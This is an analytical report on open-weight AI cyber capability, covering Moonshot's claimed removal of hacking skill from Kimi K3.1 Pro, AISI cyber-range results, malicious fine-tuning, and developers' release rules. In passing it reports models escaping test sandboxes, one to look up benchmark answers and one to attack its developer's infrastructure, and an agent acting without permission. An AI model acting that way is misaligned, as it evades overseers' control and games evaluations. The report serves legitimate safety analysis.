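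## Moonshot's claim to have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before publishing the weights. On the company's own test, the released model wrote working exploits for 81.0% of the tasks, while a version trained without the reduction did so for 90.5%. The difference may be only two tasks, and nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the comparison.

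### What Moonshot removed

Maier's newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest account of the change. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company put more computing power into post-training. It traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material in the data for mid-training, the stage between the first training on huge amounts of text and post-training. The other was a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when it succeeds at a task.

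For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It did not publish how much it removed.

Maier's conclusion that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose seems too generous. Rewarding a model for solving security tasks trains it in security skills, even if those tasks were a small part of a mix that, according to Moonshot AI, covered hundreds of fields. It is fairer to say that hacking was not the main aim of the training.

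### The internal test

Moonshot measured the effect on a private benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov (2026) explains in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the tasks reproduce real flaws in the Linux kernel, the JavaScript software Node.js and JavaScriptCore, the mail server Exim and the graphics component VirGL. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment. To prove that the exploit works, it must retrieve a hidden string. Maier adds that the software's usual protections were switched on.

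A model gets up to three attempts at each task, without tight limits on time or tokens. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four scores, all from Moonshot.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The flaws had been disclosed only recently. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, attribute a large share of real-world harm to public flaws that some users have not yet patched. Because of the hint, the test measures the ability to write exploits better than the ability to find unknown flaws.

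Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's tasks, but in the joint test by AISI and CAISI it never achieved ACE on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Luck can't explain a gap that large, so Moonshot's tasks must have been easier for K3 in some way. Their targets are more varied than the single browser engine in ExploitBench, and the loose limits on time and tokens would also have helped. K3.1 Pro's 81.0% therefore can't be compared with the 49% of ExploitBench flaws on which leading US models achieved ACE. Antipov points out that the score also doesn't mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs chosen at random.

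Allowing three attempts also hides some of the difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that succeeded on 54% of single attempts would solve about 90.5% of tasks within three, and one that succeeded on 42% would solve about 81%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrations, but the removal may have lowered the single-attempt rate by more than 9.5 points. The removal would matter less to an attacker who can keep trying, because with ten attempts per task both hypothetical models would solve more than 99%.

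### How many tasks the difference represents

Antipov, Constantin and Maier don't report how many tasks the test contains, but the scores allow a guess. If each score is the share of tasks solved, 85.7% is 6/7 and 33.3% is 1/3, which suggests a total divisible by both seven and three. The smallest such total is 21, and all four scores fit it exactly:

$$\frac{19}{21}=90.5\% \qquad \frac{18}{21}=85.7\% \qquad \frac{17}{21}=81.0\% \qquad \frac{7}{21}=33.3\%$$

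If the test had no more than about 220 tasks, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21 to produce all four figures. A test with 42 or 63 tasks is possible but would require a coincidence. With 42 tasks, all four models would have had to solve an even number of them, which has about a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

The model failed four of the 21 tasks after the data removal, compared with two before. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much by chance. With six failures in total, a split at least this uneven would occur about 66% of the time (p ≈ 0.66). The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of tasks.

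| Tasks in the test | Solved without removal | Solved with removal | p | Chance that all four scores would also fit 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19 | 17 | 0.66 | Certain |
| 42 | 38 | 34 | 0.35 | 1 in 16 |
| 63 | 57 | 51 | 0.20 | 1 in 81 |
| 126 | 114 | 102 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,296 |

Because both versions took the same test, Moonshot could also compare them task by task, which is more sensitive. In the case most favourable to Moonshot, the released version failed two tasks that the other version solved and did better on none. Even then, the p-value would be 0.5 with 21 tasks. With 63 tasks, the most favourable case would give a p-value of about 0.03, which would be fairly good evidence of a real drop.

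The number of tasks is inferred from rounded percentages, and Moonshot could settle it by publishing the count. A test this small couldn't distinguish the effect of removing security training from luck, so a high p-value doesn't show that the removal had no effect. It would be surprising if it had made no difference.

Even a larger test would leave some doubt about whether the data caused the difference between Moonshot's two models, because two training runs on identical data can also produce somewhat different models. To separate the effect of the data from this variation, the company would have to train several models of each kind, which would be very expensive at this size.

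The evidence for an improvement over K3 is much stronger. Even with only 21 tasks, a rise from seven solved to 17 has a p-value of about 0.004. The improvement is also large for a model released three months later with the same number of parameters.

### How much the removed data explains

These scores are hard to reconcile with Moonshot's account of where the ability came from. With the security material left in, K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3. Removing the material lowered the score by less than ten points, about a sixth of the gain. If it had been the main cause of the improvement, removing it should have lowered the score far more.

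The test may understate the effect of removing the data because the unfiltered version scored near the top of the scale. If the gain is measured in odds, as on CAISI's ability scale, removing the data undid about a quarter of it instead of a sixth. The removed data still does not explain most of the improvement.

General skill probably accounts for much of the rest. According to Antipov, Moonshot thinks that better programming, bug-finding and persistence over long tasks improve a model's hacking even when nobody trains it to hack. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some security material. Either way, the model kept its coding skill and seems to have kept a good deal of its hacking skill too, which is discouraging for developers who hope to release a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

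### The release principle

Moonshot justified the removal by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Maier, the company also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's December tests roughly fit that claim, as they put K3.1 Pro level with a closed model released in June.

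This is a clearer rule than most developers of open-weight models have committed to, but most of them could meet it without removing any data. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber, so a typical release would already have complied. The rule constrains only developers that have nearly caught up with closed models. Moonshot may now be one of them, since K3.1 Pro ranked fourth among all models on a general index at its launch.

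It is also unclear whether K3.1 Pro needed the removal to comply. Antipov, Constantin and Maier report no closed model's score on xdev-bench-hard, so their accounts don't show whether the unfiltered version would have passed the frontier. The only rival score Constantin gives is for V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. The unfiltered version scored higher than V4.1-Flash and the released version scored lower, each by one task if the test had 21.

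The rule doesn't specify how to measure hacking ability either, and the choice of measure could decide whether a model complies. In Z.ai's own tests, its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the flaw-finding benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this narrowly beat Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). By that benchmark alone, GLM-5.3 would have broken Moonshot's rule, although few people would call it the best hacking model overall.

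A more serious weakness is that the rule compares models' raw ability and ignores their safeguards. As with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model can be less capable than frontier models and still give some attackers more help than a closed model whose filters they can't get past.

Moonshot responds that open weights also help defenders by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. It also argues that capability should spread gradually. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues more broadly that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose with traditional methods, so AI helps them less. That argument is weaker for unskilled attackers,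 whom a capable model could help much more.

There is some early evidence on how much harm such releases do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He had pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

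Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a Firefox exploit that Epoch AI produced with GLM-5.3, an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a prepared website. This supports his view that open-weight models speed up existing risks more than they create new ones. But a month or two is a short time to judge by, and victims may not discover or report an intrusion until much later.

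Moonshot may have had other reasons for caution. AsiaOne reports that, about a week before the launch, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal came too late to have prompted the removal, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier. But the company could have anticipated such rules. K3 had also already attracted criticism. Constantin recalls that in August it escaped from a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online.

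### Whether an attacker could train the skill back

Removing data is harder to undo than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned instead of just stripping out its refusals.

The best-known experiment on this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

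Moonshot's filtering is likely to be less effective. The experiment filtered data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot reportedly removed material during mid-training and reinforcement learning, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever it had learned about security before then. Exploit writing also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, while much dangerous biology consists of specialised facts that aren't needed for most other work. And an agent that lacks a technique can often look it up, since security researchers publish detailed descriptions of their methods.

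A developer can test how easily a skill comes back by trying to retrain it, as an attacker would. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes such a test, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as good at hacking as possible by having it solve capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released earlier. OpenAI could therefore argue that even a determined attacker would not make gpt-oss better at hacking than existing closed models.

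The accounts of K3.1 Pro describe no such test, and Antipov writes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the ability that Moonshot reduced. The omission matters because Moonshot's rule concerns the absolute frontier, and the rule would mean little if a few weeks of extra training could take the published model past that frontier. Saxe argues that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them than closed ones by removing safety training and adding training in attack skills. Retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters requires a large cluster of expensive chips, so the cost would deter most people, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

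The hacking skill that Kimi K3.1 Pro still has is a much bigger concern than the small part Moonshot removed. For most attackers, restoring that part would hardly be worth the effort. If Moonshot's figures are right, retraining the model to the level of the unreleased version would raise its score from 81.0% to 90.5%.

### What outsiders can check

Moonshot AI has published the model's weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, with instructions for running them in standard software. Anyone with enough hardware can test the model on public benchmarks, compare it with K3 and V4.1-Flash on the same flaws, and check whether it trails closed models from three months earlier. A well-equipped laboratory could also run the missing retraining test.

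Outside tests of K3.1 Pro would not establish that Moonshot reduced its hacking ability. The claim depends on an unfiltered version that the company has not released, on data that it has not described in detail and on a private test. If K3.1 Pro did badly on outside tests, the reason could be that Moonshot removed the data or that the model was never very good at hacking, as may have been the case with K3. If it did well, the unfiltered version might have done even better.

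Moonshot could make its claim easier to verify without publishing a more dangerous model. Listing the flaws used in its test would show how many tasks there were and add little risk, because the flaws are already public. Moonshot could also let a body such as AISI test the unfiltered version through a private service, on tasks Moonshot had not chosen. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison with and without security data. Several such results would be better evidence than one pair of scores of whether filtering reduces hacking ability.

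## AISI's December 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December 2026, five weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, AISI reported that the model performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. No open-weight model had reached this level before. AISI treats Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, as representing the closed-weight frontier of that month, though it isn't Anthropic's most capable model.

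Moonshot's models had improved a great deal since July, when NIST reported that Kimi K3 was significantly below the most cyber-capable models. The December results don't cover The Last Ones, the range AISI had used to test K3, but K3 and K3.1 Pro can be compared indirectly through Mythos 5. Mythos 5 nearly completed that range in July, while K3 averaged little more than half the steps.

### The three ranges

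The first range, Doing Life, simulates a small company network that follows basic security guidance. The model starts inside the network, as on The Last Ones, and must complete a 23-step attack. According to Faisal, every machine runs real-time antivirus, which checks programs as they run and blocks those it recognises as malicious. These include many standard hacking tools, so an intruder may have to alter them, write new ones or use only the administrators' own tools. Faisal adds that AISI switched off weaker login methods and had the machines sign their network traffic cryptographically, which helps to stop an intruder from sitting between two machines and passing off one machine's login as its own.

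Doing Life Advanced is harder from the first step. The model starts outside the network without a password, and its only target is a vulnerable website that AISI exposed on purpose. The machines behind the website run up-to-date software, and their accounts have reduced privileges, so a stolen password gives access to less.

AISI planted a route to the final target in both Doing Life ranges, but not in the third range, Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The review found no known way to compromise the network, so a model has to find one that the builders missed.

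All three ranges are still easier to attack than a well-run company. Nobody watches the network or responds to an intrusion, so if the antivirus blocks a tool, the model can try another. In a real company, the alert might lead someone to disconnect the machine. The ranges also have no cloud services, which many companies now depend on.

K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 used the same agent harness, with tools from Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Neither had internet access, so they couldn't look up published attack methods as a real attacker's model could. Each could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit AISI had set for The Last Ones.

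### How close the two models are

The table shows how many attempts ended in a complete attack. Its intervals are calculated the same way as the earlier interval of 0.3% to 45% for K3's success rate on The Last Ones.

| Range | K3.1 Pro | 95% interval | Mythos 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
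| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0–26% | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |

The two models split five successes three to two on Doing Life, but with only ten attempts each, this near tie is weak evidence that they are equally good. If Mythos 5 really finished the range 40% of the time and K3.1 Pro only 20%, K3.1 Pro would still do at least as well as Mythos 5 in about 22% of such tests. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 20%, AISI would need almost 300 attempts per model.

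The results also don't establish that K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. Over both Doing Life ranges, K3.1 Pro completed four of 20 attacks and Mythos 5 completed two. If the models were equally good, six successes would split at least this unevenly about two times in three. Faisal reports that AISI acknowledges it can't rule out modest differences, but the results don't rule out fairly large ones either.

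The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes unfinished attempts. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro averaged 20 of the 23 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 19. K3.1 Pro's failed attempts averaged 18 or 19 steps and Mythos 5's about 18, so when either model failed, it was usually near the end. Their averages on Doing Life Advanced were also comparable, and Mythos 5's best attempt stopped at step 21. These similar averages make it unlikely that one model is far ahead of the other on networks of this kind, though the last few steps may be much harder than the rest.

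Zero Energy adds almost nothing to the comparison, because any two models too weak for a range will both score zero on it, however different they are. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which led AISI's results on The Last Ones in July, also failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The case for calling K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 comparable rests on the two Doing Life ranges.

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt on Doing Life has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The 30% rate comes from only ten attempts, so the true chance of at least one success in five could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. Retries are less useful against a real company, because each failed attempt gives the security team another chance to notice.

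### What an attack cost

K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost an average of about $42 each in API fees, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That average covers only four runs and excludes failed attempts, which an attacker would also have to pay for. If failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The true cost could be higher if failed attempts tend to continue until they reach the token limit.

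Even $420 is cheap for taking over a company network, so the price would deter few criminals. It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro is cheaper than Mythos 5 for this work because, as Martin notes, AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

### No refusals

K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to jailbreak or modify it, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove its refusal training for work like this. Like GLM-5.2, the model might still refuse some openly malicious questions.

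AISI ran K3.1 Pro through an API, which may have been Moonshot's or another company's, since other companies could also host the model by then. If it was Moonshot's, any filters on it failed to stop 32 attempted attacks. Otherwise, the result is not evidence about Moonshot's filters.

### The Astra models and Zero Energy

A week before the K3.1 Pro results, AISI had reported that two OpenAI models beat the range, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could not do. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with their cyber safeguards switched off. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

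Twelve attempts per model are enough to show a difference this large. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 74% or more, and K3.1 Pro's zero successes in 12 with a rate of 26% or less. If two equally good models made 12 attempts each and had 12 successes between them, the chance that one model had all 12 would be less than one in a million.

The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

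A setup error gave the Astra models more initial access than AISI had intended. EconoTimes describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the control model. If Sol had the same access, its failures suggest that the extra access wasn't enough by itself, but the Astra models may still have needed it. If AISI corrected the error before testing K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, those two models faced a harder version of the range than the Astra models did. Neither Faisal nor Martin mentions whether AISI corrected it.

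Other tests leave little doubt that GPT-6 Astra is a very strong hacking model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets, but not in fully hardened ones. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. Despite these similar scores, only one of them beat Zero Energy, though it did so every time. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could likewise differ more on a range harder than Doing Life Advanced but easier than Zero Energy.

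### A steady lag and a rising level

Anthropic probably released Mythos 5 on 9 June, since Epoch AI wrote that the release was on a Tuesday and Faisal put the gap between the two models at about four and a half months. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 or 24 October (accounts differ) and published the weights on 4 November. If the June date is right, the lag was about 137 days (four and a half months) to the API release and 148 days (just under five months) to the weights.

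The second date matters more to defenders because Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model after that. Both figures fall within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, so AISI says the gap has "broadly held".

However, the July estimate combined two kinds of test, while the December one used only ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 had trailed by almost seven months and V4-Pro by at least that much. Compared with those results alone, a lag of under five months would mean the gap in whole network attacks had narrowed by about two months, which is a more worrying conclusion than AISI's own.

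But the choice of closed model could account for the whole difference. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, and ten attempts per range might not have separated those two models either. If K3.1 Pro is really level with Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, it lags by about six or seven months and the gap in range results has hardly changed. Even if K3.1 Pro is somewhat better than Mythos 5, the Zero Energy results put it behind GPT-6 Astra. OffSeq's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find zero-days* (2026) shows that OpenAI had broadly released that model by 8 September, so the lag is still more than six weeks.

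AISI thinks the danger has grown even though open-weight models still trail closed ones by about the same length of time. Closed models made unusually large gains in spring 2026, and open-weight models have now begun to reach the same level. In July, GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. By December, anyone could download a model that sometimes completed an attack on a network with antivirus, signed traffic and patched machines.

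The next advance in open-weight models could be larger still. If the lag of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, the dates would be March to June. According to Martin, the NCSC also thinks open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier in 2027. These dates assume that the past year's pattern continues, but open-weight developers have not yet shown they can match a jump as large as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

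Some defenders have less time than the lag suggests, because they can't use the closed models. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. AISI could still test Mythos 5, but while such an order applies, an ordinary company outside the United States can't use the model to look for its own weaknesses. Its first chance to test its network with a model this capable may come when K3.1 Pro's weights are released, and attackers get the model on the same day.

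### Moonshot's claims in light of the test

The results support Moonshot's claim that publishing K3.1 Pro would not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, at least for attacks on networks. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for about two months when the weights came out, and it succeeded on a cyber range where K3.1 Pro never did.

Maier reports Moonshot's more specific claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Mythos 5 was almost five months old when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and AISI found K3.1 Pro level with it, with slightly more complete attacks. The samples were small enough that K3.1 Pro could still be somewhat worse, so AISI's results neither refute nor confirm the claim. Mythos 5 may also be the wrong comparison, because Anthropic restricts access to it and Moonshot's claim concerns public models. GPT-5.6 Sol might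 be a better one, since it slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, but Faisal gives no result for it on the Doing Life ranges.

AISI tested only the released version of the model, so its test can't show whether removing security data made the model worse at hacking. Moonshot also measured how the removal affected exploit writing, which AISI didn't test separately this time. A model could lose some of that skill and still do well on Doing Life.

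The test shows that, whatever Moonshot removed, the published model can still sometimes attack a small company's network from beginning to end without human help. For a company deciding how urgently to improve its defences, that matters more than how well an unreleased version would have done.

### Use in real attacks and in defence

The best-documented defensive use of a Chinese open-weight model in a real incident is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in. The company described the work soon afterwards and explained why it had chosen the model, so there is little reason to doubt that the analysis took place. But this is only one case, and Hugging Face has a business interest in promoting open models. Z.ai's own count of flaws found with GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence of wider defensive use.

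Finding out which models attackers use is harder. In November 2026, Data Governance Signal carried three reports of AI in real attacks. The security company CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, had used AI agents called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Google reported attackers using teams of AI agents and stolen credentials for language models, and the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The headlines are weak evidence about Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek because they don't name the underlying models, and a Chinese group doesn't necessarily use a Chinese model. The stolen credentials suggest that some attackers were using hosted models, since someone running a downloaded copy wouldn't need them.

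Overall attack numbers had not clearly risen by the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation by 3 November. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights the next day, so neither report covers the effects of that release. The NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily contradict them, because attackers could be using AI more often without carrying out more attacks overall.

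Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, because AI can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Both men were talking about AI in general, not only Chinese or open-weight models.

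There is also some evidence that AI agents can get into real systems as well as simulated ones. Martin reports that in summer 2026 models made by four US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) got into real systems while undergoing security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. K3.1 Pro's results on Doing Life suggest that it could do much the same.

Public records will probably undercount attacks that use downloaded models. When a criminal uses a closed model, the developer may find the misuse in its logs and publish an account of it. Moonshot has no such logs when someone runs a private copy of K3.1 Pro. Victims see only the commands that reached their machines, and can seldom tell from them which model was used.

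## What Chinese and US developers publish about safety

Outside tests of Chinese models, such as AISI's, have usually come after release. Until then, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes about its own tests and its conditions for releasing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about both than the Chinese developers do. The gap narrowed in late 2026, when Moonshot published exploit-writing scores before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights and DeepSeek set out rules for its releases.

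### Seven companies compared

The table covers the same five questions for each company. "No" means there is evidence that the company lacks the practice, while "nothing found" means there is no public evidence either way. The entries for the US companies, and some of those for Z.ai and Alibaba, rest mainly on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, so some practices may have changed since.

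| Company | Publishes cyber test results by release? | Names a cyber capability level that triggers extra protection? | Gives outside testers early access? | Reports incidents? | Says what would stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No formal level for cyber | Yes | Yes | Partly: would consider a pause, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes: "High" and "Critical" | Yes | Yes | Partly: may adjust its requirements if competitors do less |
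| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes: an alert threshold and "Cyber Uplift Level 1" | Yes | Yes | Partly: dropped its earlier pause commitments |
| Moonshot | Yes, for K3.1 Pro | Partly: the level of the best existing models | Nothing found | Nothing found | Partly: aims not to publish weights that extend the frontier |
| DeepSeek | Security benchmarks for V4.1-Flash, none for V4 | Yes, since December: L2 and L3 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Yes: unacceptable remaining risk |
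| Z.ai | Benchmark scores only | No, as of June | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Alibaba | Nothing found | No, as of June | Nothing found | One known case | Nothing found |

The US companies describe their tests as well as the scores. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a 96% success rate on 35 Cybench challenges, results on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and attempts to exploit 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network. Anthropic disclosed that it had experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability during training, as Moonshot later did.

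OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" rather than "Critical" for cyber risk because the model could not by itself produce complete exploits for well-protected real-world software. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed its alert threshold but had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. Anthropic has formal levels for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research but not for cyber, so it uses its detailed hacking results to judge risk, but they don't trigger a set response.

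Z.ai published GLM-5's CyberGym score of 43.2% only as evidence of the model's skill. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge whether Opus 4.7 was more dangerous than its predecessor. Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro is closer to Anthropic's approach because it links the model's scores to a decision to remove training data. But Moonshot published it in a launch post, which Maier distinguishes from a technical report.

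MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made a similar disclosure in December about its new M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that M4 had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and had chained flaws together to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company said it had restricted some abilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. As with Moonshot's claim, outsiders can't check the restriction without access to the unrestricted model.

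OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign that used Claude, and Google has described how attackers use AI agents. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members are all American. The forum runs a system through which members share information about threats, but outsiders can't see what they share.

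In Alibaba's one known incident, an AI agent acted without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought the company handled it properly. They also credited Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. The table still has "nothing found" for Z.ai because having a response process is different from telling the public what happened.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came too close to a dangerous level. Even so, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, also for safety reasons.

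### DeepSeek's release rules

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A model needs one approval before DeepSeek offers it as a service and another before the company publishes its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek says that before it publishes any model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own service, because downloaded copies don't include them.

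In each area of risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with other companies' models and puts it in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after the normal safety assessment.
- **L2:** it matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must also analyse how close the remaining risk is to its red lines, apply strict safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee.
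- **L3:** it matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it has recorded internally that the remaining risk is safely below the red line.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

These tiers depend on what other developers have already released. If DeepSeek built a model slightly worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro, it would be in L1 for cyber, even though K3.1 Pro sometimes completes an attack on a network with antivirus. In September, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the same model might have been in L2. One company's release can therefore reduce the checks another company has to make.

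A reasonable argument for this is that criminals gain less from a new model if they can already download one that is just as good, so the strictest checks should focus on models that would give them something new. But the argument is weaker if the first developer made a mistake. If Moonshot should not have published K3.1 Pro, L1 would still require no red-line analysis for a second model of the same ability, even though that model could still make attacks cheaper or easier.

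The tiers also depend on how DeepSeek ranks models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's private exploit-writing test, but K3.1 Pro ranked higher on a general index. Which closed models DeepSeek includes also affects the tiers. ChinaTechNews describes closed models as ones that users can reach through an API. If DeepSeek leaves out models that only selected partners can use, such as Mythos Preview, L3 will start at a lower level and the rule will be stricter.

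OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels instead describe what a model can do, whatever its competitors have released. This should make the levels harder to weaken, but OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors. Companies also judge how much a model helps defenders, and this can change a decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says the group's members should weigh those benefits because many cyber skills are useful for both attack and defence.

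DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need. Most of its members therefore work for the company that benefits from a release. Outsiders also won't see the records that justify publishing an L3 model. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had a similar objection to OpenAI, whose leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

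DeepSeek had already published V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash when it announced the policy, so those releases don't show how it will apply the rules. Liu notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's next weight release will provide some evidence, especially if the company states the model's tier and the test results behind it.

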